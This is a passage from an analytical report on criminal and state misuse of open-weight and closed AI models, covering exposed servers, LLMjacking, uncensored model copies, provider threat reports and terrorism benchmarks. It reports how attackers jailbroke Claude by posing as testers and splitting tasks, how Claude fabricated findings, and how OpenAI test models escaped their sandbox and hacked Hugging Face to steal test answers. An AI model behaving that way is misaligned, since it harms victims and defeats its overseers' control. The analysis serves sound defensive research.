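The attackers in the best documented cases were mostly competent before they had AI. Vapor Panda has been active since 2021. The group in the Thai finance ministry case had custom malware and knew the ministry's network in detail. The operator in Zhuhai succeeded only when working by hand. Two of the four groups CrowdStrike described built sophisticated software to guide their models.

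CrowdStrike's other two groups, one Russian-speaking and one Indonesian-speaking, showed less skill but still compromised several targets. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes an earlier campaign in which a Russian-speaking attacker with low-to-medium ability got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. AWS says this attacker used at least two commercial AI services but doesn't name them, so the case shows how AI can help a mediocre hacker but isn't evidence about open-weight models. CrowdStrike expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous over the next year, according to Geller's *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (2026).

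The attackers exploited ordinary weaknesses. The operator in Zhuhai relied on flaws that were already public, often with attack code available. The files from the Thai ministry case include attacks on flaws disclosed in 2017 and 2021 and scripts that try default passwords. The firewall attacker got in through exposed login pages and weak passwords, without using a software flaw, and mostly failed against better-defended targets. No model is known to have discovered a new flaw that the attackers used in any of these cases. Installing updates and requiring a second login step would have stopped much of this activity.

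The attackers mainly gained speed and the ability to work on many targets at once. KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026) reports CrowdStrike's view that Vapor Panda probably adopted the framework to gain more footholds in less time, not because its mission had changed. The Taiwanese security company TeamT5 says that attacks by Chinese state-affiliated groups have more than doubled, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). Closed models offer the same advantage, as Anthropic found in 2025 when Chinese state-linked hackers used Claude Code to run an espionage campaign.

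## Exposed servers and copies with refusals removed

People who run open-weight models on their own machines normally leave nothing for outsiders to see, which is the main reason for the detection gap. But some of these machines are reachable from the internet, and researchers can count them and occasionally read what people type. People who remove a model's refusals also often post the altered copy on Hugging Face, which publishes download counts. These two sources produced some of the biggest numbers in the debate over open weights, including 175,000 exposed servers and more than 6,500 altered models, but almost none of those numbers are counts of crimes.

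### The SentinelOne and Censys scan

Ollama, the free program that CopyCop's script and PromptLock used, accepts requests only from the machine it runs on unless the owner changes one setting. The security company SentinelOne and Censys, a company that scans the internet, spent 293 days looking for machines running Ollama that accepted requests from anyone. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, puts the total at 175,108 machines in 130 countries.

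Far fewer were online at any one time. The researchers saw 36% of the machines only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity they recorded. They may also have counted some home machines twice, since home internet addresses change. Other scans found far fewer machines. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) lists 6,077 exposed servers running vLLM and 4,234 running llama.cpp in April 2025. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints in September 2026, only 2% of which required authentication. The total depends heavily on which programs a scan looks for and how long it runs.

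The most common models were Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2, in that order. Most were compressed versions that fit on ordinary hardware, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters. A hijacker could use one of these to write phishing emails, but the model would be much weaker than the DeepSeek models hackers were paying for in 2026.

SentinelLABS also found that 48% of the machines advertised "tool-calling", and considers this the most serious risk because a model with tools can act as well as write. But the label only means the model can request tools, and the owner may not have connected any.

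The researchers could rarely confirm that safety instructions were missing. They found at least 201 machines, about 0.1% of the total, with a standard "uncensored" prompt instructing the model to drop its rules. The true number is probably higher, because they could read the system prompts of only about a quarter of the models. Reuters' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* reports that they judged that 7.5% of the readable prompts could enable harmful activity, such as hacking, harassment or fraud. That is roughly 2% of all the models they observed.

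The evidence of criminal use is weaker than the coverage suggests. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne told Reuters that people were using this computing capacity for many purposes, "some legitimate, some obviously criminal". But the scan did not record the requests people sent to the machines, only what each machine offered. The published findings describe how criminals could use the machines for spam, phishing and disinformation, and do not document any campaign that did so. A system prompt written for fraud is decent evidence of intent, but a missing password shows only that the owner was careless.

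Exposed servers are also a poor sample of private copies. Careful criminals check their settings, and a scan can't detect a laptop behind a home router. The 2% figure could therefore be far too low for private copies in general, or too high if people who write such prompts are unusually careless.

### The prompts that UpGuard read

Researchers can learn how people use models when a server leaks its users' prompts. UpGuard's *Analyzing llama.cpp Servers for Prompt Leaks* (2025) examined badly configured servers running llama.cpp, the program that first let people run LLaMA on laptops. UpGuard, a security company, collected about 1,000 prompts over 24 hours, according to a WIRED report in the AI Incident Database. Three of the servers ran role-play with invented characters, and two of those were overtly sexual. Some of the scenarios involved children.

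These prompts are direct evidence of what people did with open models, unlike the SentinelOne scan. The scenarios were fictional text with no known victim, but Hugging Face prohibits all sexual material involving minors, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. UpGuard could not tell which websites or services the prompts came from, so nobody could warn the operators or report them.

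The sample is too small to show how common such use is. UpGuard says that few llama.cpp servers are exposed and that the absolute risk of leaks is low. The role-play servers appear to have belonged to chat services with many users, who may differ from people who run a model alone at home.

### Hijacked servers

Attackers also use exposed servers to run models at the owner's expense, a practice that security companies call LLMjacking. In the summer of 2026, a Symantec decoy that imitated an unprotected AI server caught an agent built for LLMjacking. The agent's operators sent the decoy their full instructions, expecting a real model to carry them out.

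*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes the instructions, which told the model to scan for new targets, break into common web software, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. It was to continue for up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval. The operators supplied about 74 tools. A day later, the decoy received a request from another address to decode a script for installing mining software, apparently on camera servers.

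The decoy ran none of this, so the case proves that somebody built the agent and tried to use it, but not that it ever broke into anything. A long list of tools is weak evidence of success, since the agent in Zhuhai had a working model and still failed in all its automated attacks. In *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, Poireault (2026) reports that Symantec said none of the techniques was new, but that combining them in one agent lowers the skill an attacker needs.

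The decoy also received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most of the requests only checked what the server offered, tried stolen access keys or looked for exposed configuration files. Some probably came from researchers running their own scans.

Other companies have seen attackers go further:

- On 19 March 2026, someone connected an exposed Ollama server to a set of 150 hacking tools, according to Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent*.
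- On 12 June 2026, the security company Sysdig observed an attacker using an exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool.
- Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, recorded 35,000 attack sessions on a decoy over 40 days and traced some of them to an operation that sold access to other people's AI servers.

In these cases, attackers actually used exposed servers or tried to. The confirmed harm is mostly stolen computing power, which has a victim but is a far less serious crime than the break-ins the tools were designed for.

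Attackers also hijack access to closed models. Symantec's agent looked for gateways to companies' paid accounts as well, and its instructions included a jailbreak for commercial models. *LLMjacking* (2026) describes an experiment by the security company Kaspersky in which an intruder used a compromised server as a relay to Anthropic's models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that thieves who steal credentials for cloud accounts have left victims with bills in the hundreds of thousands. Unlike a stolen account, an exposed open model gives attackers access that no AI provider can cut off.

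### Counting copies with refusals removed

Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the newsletter Transformer. All three tags mean that someone has removed the model's safeguards. The tagged models made up about 0.2% of the site's public model repositories, based on a November count of about 3.27 million in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026).

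Researchers have produced three larger counts. For *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), from the group behind the Malla paper, started with models they knew to be uncensored and traced related models. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched by keyword. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the research company 10a Labs (2026) also searched by keyword, then used GPT-5 to sort the results.

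| Source | Period | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | To March 2025 | 11,598 | Altered copies, plus models that never had safeguards |
| Sokhansanj | To September 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories matching terms such as "uncensored", but also "roleplay" |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 12,360 | 3,471 original altered models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 blends of several models and 178 datasets |
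| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | More than 6,500 | Models with one of three labels |

The sources counted different things, so the lower figure for July 2026 doesn't mean that the supply fell. 10a Labs' own count rose from about 89 new original models a month before November 2025, when a tool that automates the work came into use, to about 338 a month afterwards.

The altered copies mostly work as advertised. Sokhansanj tested a selection and found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, compared with 18.8% for unmodified models. They are also becoming more capable as the models they are based on improve. In September 2026 Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts and, in a separate test with its safeguards removed, complied with every harmful request. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with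 Z.ai, but the compliance result is plausible given how often altered copies of older models comply.

Download counts probably overstate the demand for uncensored models. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or roughly 179 million in total. Nearly 20 million of those were of Mistral-7B, which Mistral AI itself released without safeguards. Seven of the ten most downloaded models on their list are ordinary releases from Mistral AI and EleutherAI, and those seven account for about 40% of all the downloads. Most people who downloaded them were probably not looking for an uncensored model.

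Download counts don't measure the number of users, either. Hugging Face doesn't publish how many people are behind the downloads, and one person may download the same file again for each new machine, as Sokhansanj explains. The counts also miss people who use a copy through an online service. Düzgün's title refers to more than 2,400 "victims" of models with hidden malware, but that figure is the number of times five models were downloaded, and nobody knows how many of those downloads infected a computer.

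### Lawful uses and the platform's rules

There are ordinary reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Security professionals use such models to investigate flaws, since they need to discuss attacks to defend against them, and novelists run into refusals when they write about violence. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process just turns a model into "an answering machine". *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the Transformer article, reports his claim that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. He gives no figures, and as a developer of such a tool he has an interest in making that claim.

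Developers' advertising supports a less flattering version of his claim. Of the models Lin and colleagues studied, about 30% were advertised for sexual role-play and only 3.6% for offensive cybersecurity. Demand therefore seems to have more to do with sex than with research or hacking, though a criminal could still use a general-purpose model advertised for neither.

Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the possible benefits don't outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make it easier to remove refusals, said he felt "a bit torn" and would like a compromise that lets people customise models without removing nearly every safeguard.

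Hugging Face's rules can be read as either allowing or banning models with refusals removed. According to ConductAtlas, the policy bans content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. A model that answers everything will write malicious code if asked, but its developer may not have designed it for that purpose. In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name indicated it was for offensive cyber operations. Other models by the same developer, labelled "unrestricted" or "abliterated", stayed up, and the company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. A developer may therefore be able to avoid removal by choosing a less incriminating name.

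Stricter enforcement would have a limited effect. 10a Labs found that other people repackage each original altered model an average of 2.4 times, often under separate accounts and sometimes on other sites, so deleting the original leaves the copies online. But three accounts had posted 52% of the compressed copies, and Hugging Face no longer hosts one of them. Removing the other two would make new models harder to find, though probably only for a while.

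### From supply to harm

The best evidence that criminals want uncensored models comes from their own forums. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about such models on three underground forums, where experienced members taught newcomers how to build cheap substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT. That is a small number of listings, but a member needs only one good guide to build a substitute. The finding supports Cisco Talos's argument that criminals with some skill don't need to buy a criminal chatbot.

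10a Labs also looked for software built on uncensored models and found 1,643 programs on GitHub. GPT-5 classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. Nobody checked the accuracy of these labels by hand. Even if every label is right, a program's publication doesn't show that anyone used it in an attack, and many programs on GitHub have few users besides their author.

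These figures are a poor guide to harm, mainly because a criminal needs only one copy. Once he has a good uncensored version of a capable model, a thousand more versions of the same model give him almost nothing. Harm might not change at all if the number of altered copies doubled next year, but a single altered copy of a much stronger model could matter more than all 6,500.

The supply of copies with refusals removed still matters to a developer deciding whether to release a model. Such copies of most popular open models are available for free, so the developer should assume that criminals will have one of the new model too, probably soon after release.

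To estimate the harm itself, investigators would have to start from the victims and examine seized computers and attackers' logs to record which model each offender used, whether its refusals had been removed, and how the offender ran it. Police already search the computers of people they arrest for fraud, but no police force is known to publish counts of these details.

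## Misuse of closed models over the same years

Since 2024, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published many of the cases of misuse they found on their closed models. These reports cover more cases than anyone has documented for open-weight models, including some larger thefts. Misuse is easier to detect on closed models, so the reports are poor evidence that criminals prefer them, but much better evidence that criminals who used open models could have done most of the same things without them.

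### What the companies reported

OpenAI published its first threat report in February 2024. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to the October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The users it banned included state-linked hackers, propagandists and organised scammers. Some users, apparently working for Chinese government bodies, asked for proposals for systems to monitor social media.

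Much of this misuse was familiar deception carried out with the help of a language model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a Chinese operation that placed long articles denigrating the United States in mainstream Latin American news outlets. OpenAI's 2026 report of the same title describes a fake dating agency, run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia using both manual ChatGPT prompting and an automated chatbot. Willison had listed automated romance scams among the dangers of LLaMA in 2023, but this scam relied at least partly on a closed model.

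In the October 2025 report, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of new tactics and no evidence that its models had given attackers "novel offensive capabilities". One group, whose targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, used ChatGPT to write phishing emails in several languages and to fix its tools, but left implausible contact details in the email signatures. A Russian-speaking malware developer got refusals when he asked directly for malicious programs, so he asked for harmless-looking components, such as code that reads the passwords stored in a browser, and probably assembled them himself.

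OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion, and it admits that it can't verify what users did outside ChatGPT. The finding is also weak evidence about speed, since a hacker who learns nothing new may still finish in an hour what used to take a day. But the conclusion is plausible for 2025. If the criminals OpenAI caught gained no new abilities from ChatGPT, similar criminals probably gained none from slightly weaker open models, though open models could still have helped them avoid bans.

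Google's assessment changed faster. Until January 2025, state-backed hackers and criminals used Gemini mostly to work more productively, according to Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had begun deploying malware that uses AI while it runs. This development involved open-weight models as well as closed ones, since LameHug used Qwen. By May 2026, the group was describing attackers' use of generative models as "industrial-scale".

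Anthropic has published the most detailed statistics. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% of the users sought help developing malware, but only 6.5% used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The share that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

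That rise doesn't show that attacks caused more damage. The rating adds up how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed, and the observed or potential impact, so malware that nobody has deployed can still score highly. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

| Company | Period | Count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 2024 to October 2025 | More than 40 | Networks disrupted and reported |
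| Google | Reported January 2025 | More than 20 | China-backed groups that used Gemini |
| Anthropic | March 2025 to March 2026 | 832 | Some of the accounts banned for cyber misuse |

These counts can't be added together or used to rank the companies. One network may use dozens of accounts, and Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify. None of the counts includes misuse the companies missed.

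### The espionage campaign on Claude Code

The best-known case is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed two months later. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions".

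The group built a framework around Claude Code. An attack went roughly like this:

1. The human operators chose a target and told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing its defences. The framework divided the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent.
2. Claude mapped the target's systems and searched them for flaws. It could do this for several targets at once.
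3. Claude wrote code to exploit a flaw and tested it. In an example from the report, the search, the code and the break-in took Claude one to four hours, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.
4. Claude collected passwords and certificates, then tried them on other systems in the network.
5. Claude searched databases and sorted the contents by their value as intelligence. A human approved what to steal.
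6. Claude documented everything, which made it easier to pass work between operators. The group appears to have handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace and volume of requests, which peaked at several operations per second. This figure measures labour, and humans still made the most important decisions. The group relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source hacking tools and used little custom malware.

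Claude exaggerated its findings, reporting login details that didn't work and presenting publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

After detecting the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days investigating. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. But the group had already broken into some of its targets.

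#### The sceptics' objections

Several security experts doubted Anthropic's account. Daniel Card called it "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, and Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that defenders use to check their systems for the same attacker. The Stack reports that Yann LeCun, then at Meta, told a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him.

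Beaumont's complaint is the most serious. Anthropic named no victims either, so outsiders had almost nothing to check. LeCun's accusation concerns Anthropic's motives, and he worked for a company that had built its AI strategy on open models. Anthropic certainly benefits when people believe its model is powerful and the company is vigilant. But the report contains embarrassing admissions, including that a simple lie got past Claude's training and that Claude made things up.

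TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes a comment that Dan Tentler, the founder of Phobos Group, made to Ars Technica. He asked why the models give attackers what they want 90% of the time when other users struggle. This seems to misread the figure, since Anthropic did not say that Claude succeeded 90% of the time. A handful of intrusions among 30 targets suggests that it mostly failed.

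Evidence from 2026 makes the main claim much easier to believe. CrowdStrike and Unit 42 described agents doing similar work with little supervision, based partly on files that attackers left exposed. These reports don't confirm the details of the 2025 campaign, but they show that an attack of this kind was possible soon afterwards. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray sensibly warned at the time that defenders would be foolish to assume AI hacking would stay weak, whatever had happened in this case.

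The group used Claude even though DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, had been available to download for about eight months. Running a private copy of R1 would have hidden the operation from every AI company, whereas the group was caught using Claude. It presumably chose Claude because it was a better or more convenient agent.

#### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says that every class of actor the company investigated had adopted the method, from state services to lone individuals. The report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and seven kinds of misuse: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (here, illicitly using Claude's output to train other models). CyberScoop notes that one operation, an "exploit foundry", belonged to Chinese undergraduates.

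Two of the cyber cases involved large thefts. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It stole the design software for a drone's vision system and, in a separate intrusion in North Africa, more than 300,000 national identity records. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until it evaded detection.

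In the other case, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Another affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of that work. The DeepSeek cases include no known theft of comparable size.

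Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and says they "aren't typical misuse", so they show what skilled users managed to do with a closed model but not how often it happened. Only one of the cases, which involved distillation, included misuse of Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The rest involved its less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic says Fable and Mythos have extra safeguards against cyber misuse, though some misuse may also have gone unnoticed.

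### AI in terrorist plots

Closed models also appear in cases where people died. Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, tracks publicly known cases in which terrorists, extremists or mass attackers used AI as an "operational assistant". In July 2026, its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reported more than 30 cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools and were "linked to more than 70 deaths". The Czech news article *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*, from Novinky.cz, gave the same totals that November.

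The announcement does not give the number of cases that involved closed models, so there is no reliable split between closed and open models. The best substitute is to look at individual cases that other sources describe, though some may not be in the tracker.

| Case | Date | Tool named | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion in Las Vegas | January 2025 | ChatGPT | Public information on explosives, ammunition and fireworks rules |
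| Attempted attack in Tira, Israel | March 2025 | ChatGPT | Consulted beforehand by a 16-year-old |
| School stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland | May 2025 | None | Drafting a manifesto and preparing |
| Bomb thrown onto New York subway tracks | June 2025 | None | Suspect said AI helped him make it |
| Explosion in New Delhi | November 2025 | ChatGPT | Research on making bombs |
| School shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada | February 2026 | ChatGPT | Describing scenarios of gun violence |
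| Suspected school attack plan in Montreal | August 2026 | None | Alleged use in planning |

The AI Incident Database is the source for the Las Vegas details, in *ChatGPT Reportedly Referenced During Las Vegas Cybertruck Explosion Planning*, and also covers the Israeli case. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes the Finnish and New York cases. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that an Al Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT before the New Delhi explosion. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* opens with the Montreal arrest.

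ChatGPT is the only tool named in these accounts, and none of them mentions an open-weight model. The detection gap probably matters less here than for phishing, because police search the suspect's phone and computer after a serious attack and could find a private model there as well as a ChatGPT account. But three of the seven cases name no tool, and plotters who are never caught won't appear in any list. Small Wars Journal (2025), which keeps its own database, also found more plotters using "freely available AI products" in 2025, which could mean free chatbots or downloadable weights.

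#### What "linked" means

Tech Against Terrorism's announcement does not define "linked". It probably means that more than 70 people died in incidents whose perpetrators had used AI in some way. That would not show that AI caused the deaths, or that fewer people would have died without it.

Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, in which eight people died, the attacker described gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's systems flagged the chats, and the company banned the account after a review but did not alert the police, according to the AI Incident Database. The ban came eight months before the shooting. If the tracker includes these eight deaths, they make up about a tenth of its total, though the chats as reported involved no practical help. The case is more relevant to what a company should do with a warning sign than to what a chatbot can teach an attacker.

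In September 2025 GNET judged that AI's specific impact was difficult to determine in the cases it listed. Experts quoted in *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* add that a would-be terrorist can fairly easily find bomb-making instructions elsewhere on the internet. This is a reasonable objection to blaming AI for the deaths, but not a conclusive one, because a chatbot can also correct mistakes and answer follow-up questions. The tracker is good evidence that violent people use ordinary chatbots, but it doesn't reliably show how much difference the chatbots made.

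### The terrorism benchmark

In a benchmark published in July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism also tested how models respond to requests a terrorist might make. It put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models and graded each response. About a third of the responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. Models refused fully in 57% of responses, and in another 15% they began with a refusal but then supplied the material.

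Models' compliance rose from 17% to 42% when a tester described a request as research without changing its technical content. Models refused roughly 80% of requests about explosives but only roughly a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons and obtaining firearms.

Tech Against Terrorism says that whether a model was open or closed did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones. Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. Two Mistral models were among the four worst. Only four of the 27 models were closed, so the comparison offers limited evidence about closed models.

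The other two models at the bottom were copies of open models with refusals removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. These results matter more than Falcon3's good ranking for a determined attacker, who can choose which copy to download. The standard versions are the relevant ones for an impulsive teenager who asks whatever chatbot is already on his phone, and among those versions the difference between open and closed models was small.

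A stripped model may comply with every request and still give wrong instructions, and the announcement does not report how accurate those two models were. The test could also understate how often models comply, since each prompt was a single question in English and the testers did not press a model that refused.

Two other tests show that closed or hosted access does not guarantee safety. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism tested more than 130 AI systems in October and 60% failed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten leading chatbots by posing as attackers. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that eight of them helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time, while Claude discouraged the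 user in 76% of responses.

### What provider control achieved

The first argument for provider control is that it produces evidence of misuse. Without Anthropic's logs, the public would probably know nothing about how the Chinese group used Claude, and Anthropic could not have warned the affected organisations. Providers' reports also help other companies. OpenAI used one of Anthropic's to link an influence operation Anthropic had disrupted to the actor behind one OpenAI had disrupted the year before. No company could do any of this for copies of a model that other people run privately.

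Refusals and bans also made attackers spend more time and money. The Russian-speaking malware developer had to break his requests into pieces. OpenAI refused some requests from the operator in Zhuhai and banned an account it believes was part of the campaign. CopyCop needed its own server after it had trouble with Western services. According to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO, Anthropic said it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. Even a modest reduction in that risk could be very valuable, though the public can't check how close anyone came to making such a weapon.

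However, these controls often worked late. Anthropic stopped the 2025 campaign only after break-ins had succeeded, and the ShinyHunters affiliates had already stolen very large amounts of data. One affiliate stole a victim's key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Banning the affiliate's own account would not have stopped this, because the stolen key made his requests appear to come from a paying customer.

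Some users return after a ban. OpenAI's October 2025 report includes new activity by Stop News, a probably Russian propaganda operation that the company had disrupted before. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that attackers may also use different AI models at different stages of their work. The hackers who targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry researched how DeepSeek could help them automate phishing, but OpenAI could not tell whether they went ahead.

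Provider control therefore did more to expose misuse and make it inconvenient than to prevent it. It probably most affected people with little skill or patience, since a state agency such as the GRU can pay for a server and run an open model on it. The misuse of closed models weakens the argument that they are safe, but open weights also make bans less effective by giving banned users more alternatives.

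### The Hugging Face incident

Refusals can also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found in July 2026. Several reports said the company had turned to a Chinese open model after American closed models refused to help it respond to a cyberattack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms this, but some coverage exaggerated the Chinese model's role.

An autonomous agent used a malicious dataset to run its own code on Hugging Face's systems, then stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials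 from leaving the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

Fortune (2026) wrote that Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to detect the attack and understand its scope. The disclosure supports only the second part. GLM-5.2 did the forensic analysis, but a separate AI-assisted monitoring system raised the alarm, and Hugging Face doesn't say which model that system used. The headline of a South China Morning Post opinion article, *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026), goes further, but nothing in the disclosure suggests that GLM-5.2 stopped the attack.

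Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacker had been a group of its own models. The company was testing their hacking skills with their refusals reduced. The models escaped the test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Nobody intended to harm Hugging Face, so this was an accident and doesn't count as misuse of either closed or open models, although the models that did the damage had never left OpenAI's control.

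The incident is evidence that open weights help defenders, who often need to give a model the same material an attacker would. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has a commercial interest in saying so, but its explanation of why the requests failed is plausible. It also wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

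Closed providers can reduce the problem by vetting defenders in advance. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for security work. This is a reasonable solution for a well-known company, but a small company that discovers an intrusion outside working hours may not have time to apply.

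## Whether harm rose measurably

People have misused both open and closed models, but a list of cases doesn't show how much crime would have happened without the models. A large effect from open-weight models might appear in statistics on fraud, phishing or hacking, and some of these figures did rise after 2022. However, no known study separates the effect of open models from that of closed ones, and most of the statistics lack the information needed to do so.

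### What a measurable effect would require

A researcher who wanted to show that an open release raised harm would need four things:

- a count of the harm, made in the same way before and after the release
- the date when offenders could start using the model
- a comparison group that the release did not affect
- a way to tell whether offenders used an open model or a closed one

Suppose a company publishes an open model that writes unusually good Japanese, in a month when no closed model changes. If phishing in Japanese doubles over the next six months while phishing in Korean stays level, the release is a likely cause. If police also find copies of the model on seized computers, the evidence against it becomes strong.

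The effect of a real release is hard to isolate. Everyone can download the weights on the same day, so there is rarely an unaffected group for comparison, and closed models keep improving at the same time. Offenders also take weeks or months to adopt a new tool, so it is unclear when any effect should appear. Attributing harm to open rather than closed models is even harder, because victims see the message but not the program that wrote it.

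AI companies' case reports usually name the model used, but they miss most misuse of private copies. This gap doesn't distort the FBI's totals, which count stolen money whichever model the thief used, but those totals don't record the model.

### Losses, phishing and AI incidents since 2021

The table shows two yearly series alongside the main releases. The loss figures come from the annual reports of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center and cover losses that people reported to it. The phishing figures come from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that counts distinct phishing websites.

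| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Phishing sites counted by APWG | Model releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 2.85 million | GPT-J |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 4.74 million | ChatGPT (30 November) |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | Almost 5 million | LLaMA leak (3 March), GPT-4 (14 March), Llama 2 (18 July), Mixtral (8 December) |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 3.76 million | Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 |
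| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 3.8 million | DeepSeek-R1 (20 January), gpt-oss (August) |

#### Losses

Reported losses tripled in four years, but the timing is not evidence that AI caused the increase. Losses grew fastest in 2022, by about 49%, which was too early for any of these models except GPT-J to have contributed. ChatGPT was available only for the last month of that year. Growth slowed to about 21% in 2023, the year of the LLaMA leak, then rose to 33% in 2024 and was 26% in 2025. AI may still have contributed, since losses might have grown more slowly without it.

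Part of the increase also reflects a larger number of complaints. The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, 17% more than the 859,532 it received in 2024, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The average loss per complaint therefore grew by only about 7%. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) reports that fraud accounted for 85% of the losses. Most of that money was lost to schemes such as fake investments, which existed long before language models.

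In its 2025 report the FBI also counted AI-related losses separately for the first time. According to PPC Land, it linked 22,364 complaints and more than $893 million in losses, about 4% of the total, to AI. SecureWorld calls this figure a minimum because it includes only cases where the victim noticed AI and reported it. Investment fraud victims who mentioned AI, for example, lost $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to that type of fraud.

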